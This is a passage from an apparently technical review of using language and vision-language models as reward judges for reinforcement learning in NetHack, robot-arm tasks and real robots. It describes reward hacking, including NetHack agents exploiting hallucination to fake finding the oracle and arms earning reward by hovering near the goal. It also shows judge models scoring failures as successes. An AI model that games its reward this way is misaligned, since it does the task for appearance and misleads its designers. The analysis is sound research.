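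4. Stay alive until the hallucination makes that monster look like the oracle.

The environment tested for success by checking whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it marked the task complete and awarded the 50 points. This is a false positive reward, a reward for behaviour that did not meet the goal.

The fault was in the environment's success test, not in the judge's labels. Agents trained only on the 50 points did not find the trick, presumably because they rarely survived long enough. The intrinsic reward taught agents to survive and fight, and the 50 points gave them an incentive to use those skills to perform the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour on their own produce unwanted behaviour when added together. They suspect that it can also happen elsewhere, for example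 in chatbots, but their evidence is one task in one game. Still, it is plausible that a designer who adds a language model's reward to an existing one needs to recheck a success test that weaker agents did not exploit, because the new agents will be more capable.

Rewording the prompt removed the behaviour. The new version asked for nearly the same thing, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", mentioned improvement, and invited the judge to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on the new labels went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Rewording is not a reliable fix, because nobody could have told from the two prompts which one would lead to the hack, and both worked equally well on the score task. It is safer to watch the trained agent again after any change to the prompt, however small.

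Klissarov and colleagues also closed the loophole directly by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif's agents still found the oracle in this version, but less often. So they had some of the skill the task was meant to measure, but the 30% overstates it. Zheng and colleagues knew about the hack but kept the original version of the task in their later experiments, so their oracle results may also overstate the agents' skill.

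### Images in place of messages

Few environments print text messages as NetHack does. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the messages with pairs of images and Llama with a vision-language model, usually Gemini Pro. In the first of two queries, the model described both images and how they differed with respect to the goal. The second query turned that description into a label favoring the first image, the second image or neither. On three of four tasks, agents succeeded more often with two queries than with one. Unlike Motif, RL-VLM-F discarded the "neither" pairs.

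Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true progress in each image. The labels were right more often than wrong on all seven tasks, and most reliable when the two images differed a lot. Because of the labeling errors, the fitted reward rose and fell several times along a successful run, though on two of the three robot-arm tasks it still peaked near the end. Agents trained with this reward still did at least as well on six of the seven tasks as agents trained on error-free labels from the environment's own reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the environment's hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

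The robot-arm tasks had favourable conditions: the gripper started close to the object, the camera pointed straight at the object, and the arm was invisible in the judge's images. Images from a real camera above our shelf would be harder to judge.

Each comparison also requires two images, and the query is wasted if the pair is discarded. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore has Gemini rate one piece of behaviour at a time, for example as "bad", "average" or "good". Every answer is usable, but ratings cause two problems that comparisons mostly avoid.

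Early in training, nearly all behaviour is rated bad. A reward model can then match most labels by always predicting "bad", without learning what good behaviour looks like. To prevent this, ERL-VLM includes every rating in each training batch and gives the rare ones more weight.

The other problem is wrong labels, which do more damage with some loss functions than with others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a label to which the reward model gives a probability of 1% has a loss of −log 0.01 = 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a label given 50%. The unlikely label therefore counts almost seven times as much, and unlikely labels are often the judge's mistakes. Luu and colleagues used the mean absolute error instead, which gives losses of 1.98 and 1 for the same two labels. This change improved the agents more than any other. A scale with four levels worked worse than one with two or three, probably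 because the judge did not apply them consistently.

With the same number of queries, ERL-VLM matched RL-VLM-F at opening a drawer and beat it on the other two robot-arm tasks and on four kinds of household chore. Ni and colleagues found the opposite, that comparisons did better than ratings. The number of labels explains part of the disagreement. For the chores, Luu and colleagues allowed only 75 queries per task, and a single comparison contains so little information that RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. Ni and colleagues collected about 5,000 labels per task. But on the robot arm, Luu and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries, and ratings still did better. The two groups used different versions of Gemini and only three runs per result, so I would not put much weight on either ranking. Ratings look like the better choice when queries are very scarce, and otherwise both are worth trying.

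ERL-VLM has also worked on a real robot. Luu and colleagues recorded 50 human-controlled demonstrations of each of three tasks, had Gemini rate them, and trained on the recordings. The resulting policy opened a drawer in 60% of attempts. A policy trained on the same recordings with a reward only for success succeeded in 37% of attempts, and one trained by plain imitation succeeded in 23%.

### Ranking goals instead of fitting a reward

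A reward model must score every state sensibly, so mistaken labels anywhere can distort it. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) uses comparisons more narrowly, to find one good image of the goal. It keeps up to ten candidate images and adds a new one from the agent's latest episode only if the judge ranks it closer to the goal than the current best candidate. The judge also compares the candidates with one another, and each verdict raises or lowers their ratings by the Elo method used in chess. A wrong verdict shifts a rating by a limited amount, and later verdicts can correct it.

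The image with the highest rating becomes the target, and the agent's reward is minus its distance from that target:

reward = −‖z − z*‖

Here z and z* are codes of 16 numbers each, for the current image and the target. A separate network learns these codes from all the images the agent has seen, without labels. The judge therefore only has to pick the target, and the distance between the codes gives the reward for every other image. As the agent improves, it produces better candidates, and the target gets closer to the finished task.

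GoalLadder averaged about 95% success on two simple control tasks and five robot-arm tasks, compared with about 45% for RL-VLM-F at the same rate of queries. It solved the arm tasks after about 4,500 queries on average. An earlier method that fits a reward model needed about 15,000 labels to do as well, even though its labels contained no errors. GoalLadder's real advantage over RL-VLM-F is probably smaller than these results suggest, because Zakharov and Whiteson left the arm visible in the images, and Wang and colleagues had designed RL-VLM-F for images without it.

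The method's weakness is that it treats pictures that look alike as equally good. A cup held one centimetre above the shelf looks almost the same as a cup standing on it, so the agent would lose very little reward by never letting go of the cup. GoalLadder also requires a goal that a single image can show, which rules out tasks such as walking with a certain gait.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences. This removes the reward-training stage, but it leaves no reward function to inspect or reuse for another agent.

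### Labelling once or labelling throughout

Motif collects all its labels before the agent starts learning, while RL-VLM-F and GoalLadder collect theirs during training. This timing affects what the designer needs at the start and how easy the reward is to check.

Labelling the data only once, at the start, requires a varied set of observations. Motif's came from an agent that had trained for a billion steps on the game score. Zheng and colleagues object that this assumes a reward good enough to produce varied play, which the method itself should provide. A designer who already has such a reward has less need of one from a language model. Their system, ONI, starts with no data. While the agent plays, Llama 3.1 8B labels the most recent game messages, and the reward model and the policy both learn.

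They tried three ways of using the labels:

- **Look-up.** The judge marks each message as helpful or not, and the system stores the answer. A message that has no answer yet earns 0.
- **Classification.** A small network learns to predict those same marks, so it can also judge new messages.
- **Ranking.** The judge compares pairs of messages, as in Motif.

Classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks, but did somewhat worse on the oracle task. Look-up was nearly as good, because the same messages keep appearing early in the game. Ranking was no better than classification, which qualifies the case for comparisons. A judge can tell that "You kill the newt!" is good news without comparing it to another message. Zheng and colleagues expect comparisons to help more when observations vary more. They did not test this, but it fits the results with images.

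Ranking also failed completely when Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages before forming the pairs, which they did to show the judge more variety. The blank message, which the agent sees constantly, became one of about 70,000 entries, so it rarely appeared in a pair and the reward model probably never learned a reliable value for it. Training worked when the pairs reflected the agent's actual experience, duplicates included.

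The argument for labelling throughout training is that the agent's behaviour changes, so early labels may not cover what it does later. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong, where labels collected only at the start of training produced an agent that never tried to score. Motif was surprisingly robust to this problem. When Klissarov and colleagues removed every pair that included an episode with a score above 700, about 100,000 pairs remained and the agents were only slightly worse. Performance collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs were left. But NetHack's messages are short and repetitive, whereas images of a robot arm late in training may look nothing like the ones labelled at the start. RL-VLM-F, ERL-VLM and GoalLadder all label throughout training when they run in simulation.

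Labelling throughout training also has drawbacks. The reward changes while the policy is learning from it, so methods such as RL-VLM-F recalculate the reward for all stored experience each time they refit the reward model. A fixed set of labels is also easier to check. Klissarov and colleagues could list the messages with the highest and lowest rewards and test new prompts on the same pairs. When labels arrive during training, a check at the start provides little information about the reward the agent ends up with.

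Two other methods take the second route using text. LAPP, a 2025 method for legged robots and robot hands, has a language model compare recordings of the robot's states and actions during training, without captions or pictures. The method in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) also double-checks the labels to reduce the randomness in the language model's answers.

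### Asking the model less often

The number of answers these methods use varies enormously:

| Method | What the judge sees | When it labels | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Two game messages | Before training | 500,000 |
| ONI (look-up or classification) | One game message | During training | About 810,000 |
| RL-VLM-F | Two images | During training | 500 to 20,000 per task |
| ERL-VLM | One image or a short sequence | During training in simulation | 10,000 per robot-arm task, 75 per household task |
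| GoalLadder | Two images | During training | About 4,500 per robot-arm task |

Many of those answers are redundant. Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded 99% of ONI's labels, and agents trained with the classifier did about as well as before. Look-up did much worse because it can't generalise from the messages that remain. Running the judge on four graphics cards instead of one produced far more labels but no clear improvement. It therefore makes sense to start with few labels and add more only if the agent's performance improves.

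A more selective approach is to spend the expensive queries where they matter. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a small, cheap model of the CLIP type to label every pair, according to which clip looks more like the written goal. These labels are often wrong. Their system, ROVED, therefore compares each one with the reward model's current prediction, and measures the disagreement as minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label. If the cut-off points were 0.5 and 3, for example, it would treat three labels like this:

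| Probability the reward model gives to the cheap label | Disagreement | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | The system keeps the label |
| 30% | 1.2 | The pair may go to the expensive labeller |
| 2% | 3.9 | The system reverses the label |

The expensive labeller can be a person or a large vision-language model, and it labels only as many of the uncertain pairs as the budget allows. Its answers are also used to fine-tune the cheap model, which improves that model's labels. In the real system, the lower cut-off changes during training.

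On simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched or beat a standard method that sends every pair to the expensive labeller, with 50% to 80% fewer such queries. When Ghosh and colleagues reused the fine-tuned model on related tasks, the total reduction in these queries rose to between 75% and 90%. The riskiest part is the automatic reversal, which assumes that when the reward model's prediction strongly contradicts a label, the prediction is right. If the reward model has confidently learned something false, such as that a hand in front of the cup is grasping it, the system will reverse correct labels and never send those pairs to anyone who could notice the mistake.

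## Scoring images by similarity to a written goal

A small CLIP-type model, the kind ROVED uses for labeling, can also supply the reward itself, without any labels or calls to a large language model. The designer describes the goal in one sentence, such as "a cup standing on a shelf", and the reward at each step measures how well the camera image matches it. This approach had some early successes but came last on images in the comparisons of request types.

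### From a caption to a reward

CLIP has one network for images and one for sentences, and both produce embeddings of the same size. Training on captioned images moved the two embeddings closer together when a caption belonged to an image and further apart when it did not. Each embedding defines a direction in a space with many dimensions, and an image and a sentence about the same thing should point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

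reward = cos θ = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖)

Here s is the embedding of the current image and g is the embedding of the goal sentence. If embeddings had only two numbers and g were (0.6, 0.8), an image with embedding (1, 0) would earn a reward of 0.6, and an image with embedding (0.8, 0.6) would earn 0.96. The program computes g once, so each further reward only requires running the image network.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this reward, which they call VLM-RM, to train a simulated humanoid on eight poses. The prompt for kneeling was "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of the poses with 100% success: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and never crossed its arms or stood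 on one leg. Standing with crossed arms looks much like ordinary standing, and the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. These figures are from the best of four training runs, chosen by the CLIP reward, and one member of the team judged the episodes.

Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced a reward that trained the robot to kneel, and the other three led to 0% success. Agreement between the reward and human labels had improved smoothly with model size, so it was a poor predictor of the size at which training would start to work.

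The simulation's appearance also affected the results. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. In a simpler task, where a car had to reach the top of a hill, training succeeded only after Rocamonde and colleagues replaced the plain line drawing with a textured mountain. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* concludes more generally that choosing the viewpoint, background and drawing style is part of designing such a reward.

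### Removing what every image shares

Most of the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling" applies to every image, since the robot is always there. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a neutral baseline description, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line from it to the goal in the embedding space. Movement along the line should represent kneeling, while movement away from it should mostly represent irrelevant things such as the background.

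With all embeddings scaled to length 1, their correction amounts to splitting the distance between image and goal into a part along the line, d₁, and a part at right angles to it, d₂:

reward = 1 − ½ (d₁² + (1 − α)² d₂²)

At α = 0, the reward is the plain cosine similarity. At α = 0.5, the squared distance from the line counts a quarter as much as at α = 0, and at α = 1, only the position along the line counts. Middle values generally worked best, probably because two short sentences do not capture everything relevant. The correction smoothed the reward for the textured hill and helped small CLIP models most. The humanoid results above did not use it.

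### Video, and a list of other goals

A single image of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the robot is opening or closing it. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores video, using a network trained on short videos of people doing everyday tasks, paired with descriptions. When the episode ends, the agent receives its only reward, which is the similarity between a 32-frame video of the episode and either a sentence describing the task or a video demonstration.

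Using RoboCLIP's reward with sentences such as "robot closing green drawer", agents learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. They earned more than twice the true task reward of agents trained by two inverse reinforcement learning methods from one demonstration. This is a weak baseline because those methods normally need many demonstrations, although they had access to exact positions and RoboCLIP's reward did not. When Sontakke and colleagues instead used ordinary CLIP to score the last image of each episode, the scores provided no useful signal.

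On harder tasks, such as turning on a tap, the arm approached the object but did not complete the task until the team fine-tuned the policy on a demonstration that included the robot's actions. A simulated kitchen looked so unlike the training videos that the reward there relied on a demonstration video from the same kitchen. Agents also copied the demonstrator's habits, and one opened a cabinet with the same twirl of the wrist. Sontakke and colleagues chose the best policy using the true task reward, which a designer who needs RoboCLIP would not have.

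Neither method provides a natural point at which the task counts as done. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, obtained one by comparing the goal with other goals that are possible in the same environment:

p = exp(s · g / τ) / Σ exp(s · g′ / τ)

The sum runs over all the goals g′ in the list, including g, and τ controls how much small differences count. The agent earns a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the image's similarities to three goals are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 and τ is 0.01, the first goal gets a probability of about 95%. Raising all three similarities by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so this step also removes some of what every image shares.

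Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated phone. Across models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones gave more accurate rewards on recorded episodes and produced better agents, but even a larger model cannot correctly score a grip that the image does not show. Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions usually describe what an image shows. The true reward stayed below the model's reward, but the two rose together throughout training.

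### Worse than exploring without instructions

Most of these tasks are short. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested similarity rewards on three longer ones: the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge, a Minigrid maze in which the agent must touch objects in a given order, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. A written walkthrough divided each task into instructions. The agent earned reward for similarity to the current instruction until it reached a cap, and then the system moved to the next instruction.

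One reward model, Pixl2R, scored the latest frame. The other, ELLM-, scored recent changes and was a variant of ELLM, a system that sets goals for an agent. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on expert play and used it in both models. They compared these rewards with DEIR, a language-free intrinsic reward for unfamiliar observations.

Averaged over the three tasks, agents trained with Pixl2R scored 49% below those trained with DEIR, and agents trained with ELLM- scored 41% below. On every task, both did slightly or much worse than an agent with no extra reward. The walkthrough partly explains the Crafter result. Its fixed order of steps didn't allow for events such as a zombie attack, and Huang and colleagues found that it hindered the agent.

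They trace the errors to two weaknesses of similarity. The first is that sentences with similar wording get similar embeddings even if they describe different outcomes, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The second is that similarity largely ignores whether the steps are complete and in the right order. To test for these weaknesses, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions. In the cup task, their changes would look like this:

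| Change | Recording | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The placing of the cup, played backwards | "Put the cup on the shelf" |
| Negated | The arm puts the cup on the shelf | "Do not put the cup on the shelf" |
| Swapped | The arm places the cup, then closes the door | "Close the door, then place the cup" |
| Truncated | The arm places the cup and stops | "Place the cup, then close the door" |

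The altered pairs still got high scores, although the fine-tuning data had included similar alterations as examples of what not to reward. Another version of the truncated test is less convincing because the recording showed both steps and the instruction named only the first, so a high score is arguably correct.

The same errors showed up during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs, and they repeated the easy part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, without making the difficult jump. On held-out recorded examples from Crafter, about 98% of the pairs that the fine-tuned models accepted were correct, yet agents trained with rewards from these models did badly. Agents in training reach many situations that never occur in recordings of experts.

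### Why a wrong reward can hurt more than a missed one

A judge's mistakes also weigh more when success is rare. Suppose that a policy puts the cup on the shelf in 5 of 100 episodes. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly rewards only 5% of failures:

- rewarded successes: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- rewarded failures: 0.05 × 95 = 4.75

More than half of the rewarded episodes are failures. If the policy succeeded in 50 of 100 episodes, the same judge would reward 45 successes and 2.5 failures. A stricter judge that rewarded only half of the successes and 1% of the failures would initially reward 2.5 successes and 0.95 failures. It would miss far more successes, but 72% of its rewards would be correct.

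If the mistakes were random, training could still average them out, because a success would earn 0.9 on average and a failure only 0.05. They are much more dangerous when they follow a pattern. If the 5% consists of episodes where the arm holds the cup just in front of the shelf, that behaviour earns 1 every time. It is easier than placing the cup and earns slightly more on average, so training will make it more common and raise the share of wrongly rewarded failures far above 5%. Missed successes don't reinforce a wrong behaviour in this way, but if the judge misses every success, the agent has nothing to learn from.

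Huang and colleagues also make a formal argument, which rests on these assumptions:

- The environment pays 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.
- Every route to the goal has to pass through the steps in the instructions.
- The similarity reward acts as an estimate of a state's value, meaning the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from there.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps from the goal has a value of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, and a state 10 steps away has a value of 0.90. If the judge wrongly accepts a part of the task that the agent skipped, the agent may appear to be 10 steps from the goal when it is 50 steps away, because it still has to go back. A false positive makes the estimated value too high, and a missed success makes it too low.

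They then apply an existing result about learning from such estimates. The gap between the learned policy and the best one has two parts, one from imperfect training and one from errors in the estimates. If the estimates are never too high, the second part stays below a fixed limit. Even one overestimate can break the condition that limit depends on, and a policy that steers toward overvalued states may then reach more and more of them.

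This conclusion is weaker than it may seem because it compares guarantees rather than actual losses. A judge that never rewards anything satisfies the condition perfectly but is useless. The second assumption also fits a fixed route through Montezuma's Revenge much better than it fits survival in Crafter.

Huang and colleagues found more direct support in an experiment with a simulated judge. They either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added one-off rewards of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards lowered the final score more, although each was a tenth the size of a correct one. But a game has many more irrelevant states than subgoals, so equal percentages probably meant far more false rewards than missing ones. The experiment shows that small false rewards can do serious damage, but it doesn't compare the effect of a single false reward with that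 of a single missing one.

### Paying once, and paying less for common signals

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous score with a single payment for each instruction. The similarity has to exceed a threshold, set so that 90% of known correct examples pass. BiMI then subtracts a term for how common the signal is:

reward = max(1 − p(instruction), 0) if the similarity passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

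Here p is the instruction's share of all threshold passes in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 40% of them, the reward for it is 0.6, while the reward for an instruction that accounts for 2% is 0.98. The term comes from mutual information, a measure of how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it has followed. It reduces the reward for instructions that pass the threshold whatever the agent does, because those passes reveal very little about which instruction the agent followed.

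The scores for ELLM- were as follows, with higher being better:

| Reward added to the environment's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Similarity with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

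BiMI clearly improved on plain similarity in Minigrid. It did worse in Crafter because the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI gives less reward for frequent events. The single reward without the frequency term scored 11.1 in Crafter, slightly better than plain similarity.

Adding the language-based reward to the novelty reward helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, raising the score from 0.174 to 0.279. It made almost no difference in Minigrid, and in Crafter the novelty reward alone did much better. BiMI without novelty never matched DEIR.

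### Adapting the embeddings to the task

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changed the similarity itself. It used ten MetaWorld robot-arm tasks in which the environment gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and added a small similarity reward from LIV, a CLIP-like model built for robot control. On the door-opening task, the arm moved to where the gripper would be once the door was open, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never had a success to learn from.

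FuRL leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network on top of each of its two embeddings. From the agent's own episodes, these networks learn to score images from successful episodes higher than images from failures, and later images in a successful episode higher than earlier ones. Before the first success, FuRL ranks images by their closeness to a picture of the goal. During this stage, a second agent trained only on the success reward takes turns controlling the arm, which helps the arm escape from places such as the corner by the door.

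| Reward and method | Mean success on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% |
| Success only | 37% |
| Success and LIV similarity | 28% |
| The same, with the second agent taking turns | 54% |
| FuRL without a goal picture | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Unadapted similarity therefore made the success reward less effective. With CLIP in place of LIV, the unadapted similarity made almost no difference (38%), while FuRL reached 70%. FuRL's advantage over the success reward alone was smaller when the goal moved between episodes (65% versus 50%).

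Every method scored 0% on inserting a peg and on picking up an object and placing it elsewhere (essentially our cup task). Both tasks require a grasp followed by a precise movement, and the agents never succeeded by chance. FuRL needs at least an occasional success before it can learn to recognize success.

### Similarity rewards in 2026

Researchers still use similarity in 2026, but rarely as the only reward for a new robot task. According to *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, the field has been moving from matching single images to estimating progress over time, often with video models trained to judge it. Similarity remains useful as an inexpensive way to produce initial labels, as in ROVED, and as a baseline for newer methods. Researchers also continue to adapt CLIP-like models. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, lists a study by Roy, Barbeau and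 Desrosiers that compares ways of training them as reward models, because differences in data and test conditions had made earlier results hard to compare.

A designer can check whether similarity suits a task before training by scoring each frame of one successful recording. There is little reason to train an agent on the reward if it doesn't rise as the cup approaches the shelf, or if it is just as high when the cup is hovering in front of the shelf as when it is on the shelf. This is only a first check, because an agent may discover odd behaviour that the recording doesn't contain.

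## Training vision-language models to judge robot progress

A progress judge takes an instruction and a video, and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. For "put the cup on the shelf", it might output 0% before the arm moves, 50% once the arm has lifted the cup, and 100% once the cup is on the shelf and the hand has let go. Researchers first tried to get these estimates by carefully prompting general models. More recently, several groups have trained models specifically to estimate progress. Their main difficulty is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so there are few failures to learn from.

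### Shuffling the frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that asking a vision-language model for the percentage of the task completed at each frame fails when the frames are shown in order. The percentages tend to rise steadily whatever the video shows, probably because the model can give a plausible answer from frame order alone.

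Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this shortcut by shuffling the frames. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the opening frame as a reference, then 30 frames in random order, and estimated the progress in each as a percentage. Without the order, it had to look at what had happened to the objects. The opening frame is needed because many videos make equal sense backwards. For example, a video of putting a cup on a shelf looks much like one of taking it off, played in reverse.

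Ma and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. On one large set of robot demonstrations, GVL averaged 0.74. The average was −0.08 when the model judged each frame in a separate query, because its answers were inconsistent across queries.

A failed attempt usually gets a low correlation, since frames of fumbling and repeated tries are hard to put in order. GVL can therefore detect success by accepting only videos with a correlation above 0.5. In six simulated tasks with two-armed robots, 71% of the videos it accepted were real successes, compared with 33% when the same kind of model directly answered whether the robot had succeeded. When the frames weren't shuffled, successes and failures had nearly the same correlations.

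The method depends heavily on the camera view. Ma and colleagues used the estimates to train real robots by imitation, giving more weight to actions that raised the estimated progress. The weighting helped on four of seven tasks, made no difference on one, and hurt on two. Successes in ten trials fell from 6 to 4 for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 (with partial credit) for removing gears. Those two tasks had the lowest correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, and the overhead camera did not show their progress clearly. As with similarity rewards, a few successful recordings are enough for a first check, though the correlation means little for tasks such as stirring, where the frames have no single right order.

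### Playing successes backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on top of fixed image and sentence encoders. In a successful video of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. If the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is 0 for every frame.

A network trained only on successful attempts can learn the same shortcut as Gemini and raise its progress estimate as time passes. ReWiND therefore creates examples of failure by rewinding videos of successes. For example, if a 100-frame video shows an arm putting a cup on a shelf, the system might stop at frame 60 and play the previous 20 frames backwards, so that the arm seems to lose the cup. The target progress value rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40.

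Zhang and colleagues tested the judge by having it rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at tasks it had not trained on. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.82, compared with 0.56 without rewinding and 0.32 for GVL. When they also told the network the position of every frame, its estimates followed successful videos more closely (0.85 instead of 0.79), but it ranked attempts worse (0.71 instead of 0.82). A judge that performs well on successful videos can therefore still be weak at recognising failures.

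Policies trained with ReWiND's reward reached 79% success on eight new simulated tasks, about twice the rate of the best competing reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. The judge was trained on about 356,000 public robot recordings, but it also needed demonstrations from the simulator used for the eight tasks, five for each of 20 tasks. Without them, the ranking correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18. A person also had to reset the scene and signal each success, which added a bonus to the robot's reward. A threshold on the judge's output could not replace that signal, because the range of its estimates varied from task to task.

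### Making failures by changing the instruction

Rewinding produces only one kind of failure, in which the robot loses progress it had made. *RoboReward* (January 2026) describes a broader method. It draws mainly on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and turns successful demonstrations into failures in two ways.

The first way is to keep the video and change the instruction. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot, the video is a partial success for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot". GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees. A smaller model then writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects any whose score does not fit. The second way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. The data also include real failures from RoboArena, a project in which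 people scored robots' attempts at many tasks.

Every video gets a score for its final state. The right-hand column applies the scale to the cup:

| Score | Meaning | The cup task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The arm has moved a plate instead |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The cup is slightly nearer the shelf |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | The cup stands beside the shelf |
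| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet | The cup is on the shelf, but the hand still holds it |
| 5 | Every requirement is met | The cup is on the shelf and the hand has let go |

The team fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 scored videos to produce RoboReward 4B and 8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 other videos with scores that a person had checked. They measured mean absolute error, where scoring a video 4 instead of the correct 5 counts as an error of 1.

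| Judge | Mean error, all sources | Mean error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its ability. It planned the altered instructions and checked the scores, and the people who verified the test videos saw its explanation for each score. The RoboReward models may benefit too, since they learned from scores made in the same way. The RoboArena column is a fairer test because people originally gave those scores. There, fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by only 9%, compared with 25% overall. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 videos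 but hardly affects the overall figure, which weights 23 sources equally.

No judge did well on every source. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one source to 1.37 on another. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, ranked eleventh. The ranking includes no general model released after December 2025, so it is weak evidence of which one is best now. Newer models in the ranking were not reliably better, since GPT-5.2 had a larger error (0.887) than GPT-5.

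The made failures turned out to be essential. The team retrained the 4B model with parts of the data removed:

| Training data for the 4B model | Mean error, all sources | Mean error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No made failures of either kind | 1.450 | 0.797 |

RoboArena's real failures were enough to teach the judge to score RoboArena's own robot, but what it learned did not carry over to other robots. Without artificial failures, the fine-tuned judge was much worse overall than the same model before fine-tuning (1.032). This makes sense because every Open X-Embodiment video in its training data had a score of 5.

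In simulation, more accurate judges tended to produce better policies. The team saved a judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train policies on three tasks. The correlation between the judge's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.83. Because these were versions of one model on a few similar tasks, the result is weaker evidence for choosing between different kinds of judge, and it doesn't settle how far to trust such offline scores in general.

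### RoboReward on a real robot

The real-robot test used a small arm and two tasks that RoboReward had not seen in training. The arm's policy had learned from demonstrations but rarely succeeded. Reinforcement learning then improved it for 6,000 steps with a reward at the end of each episode. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Pick up a toy monkey and place it on a towel | Open a drawer |
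|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, each success changes the success rate by 5 percentage points. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini on the toy task (10 successes against 2) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 80% and 90% on the drawer task is only two trials.

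Some of Gemini's mistakes were basic. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the team asked it to describe that video, Gemini said the gripper's fingers closed on the handle and pulled. It gave only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to an attempt in which the arm was still holding the toy above the towel.

Human reward did best and did not take many judgements. An episode lasted at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps could be as few as 86 episodes. If somebody is already there to reset the scene, asking them to mark each success adds little work. An automatic judge saves more work when robots reset themselves, or when reward is needed more than once per episode.

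### One score per episode or one at every step

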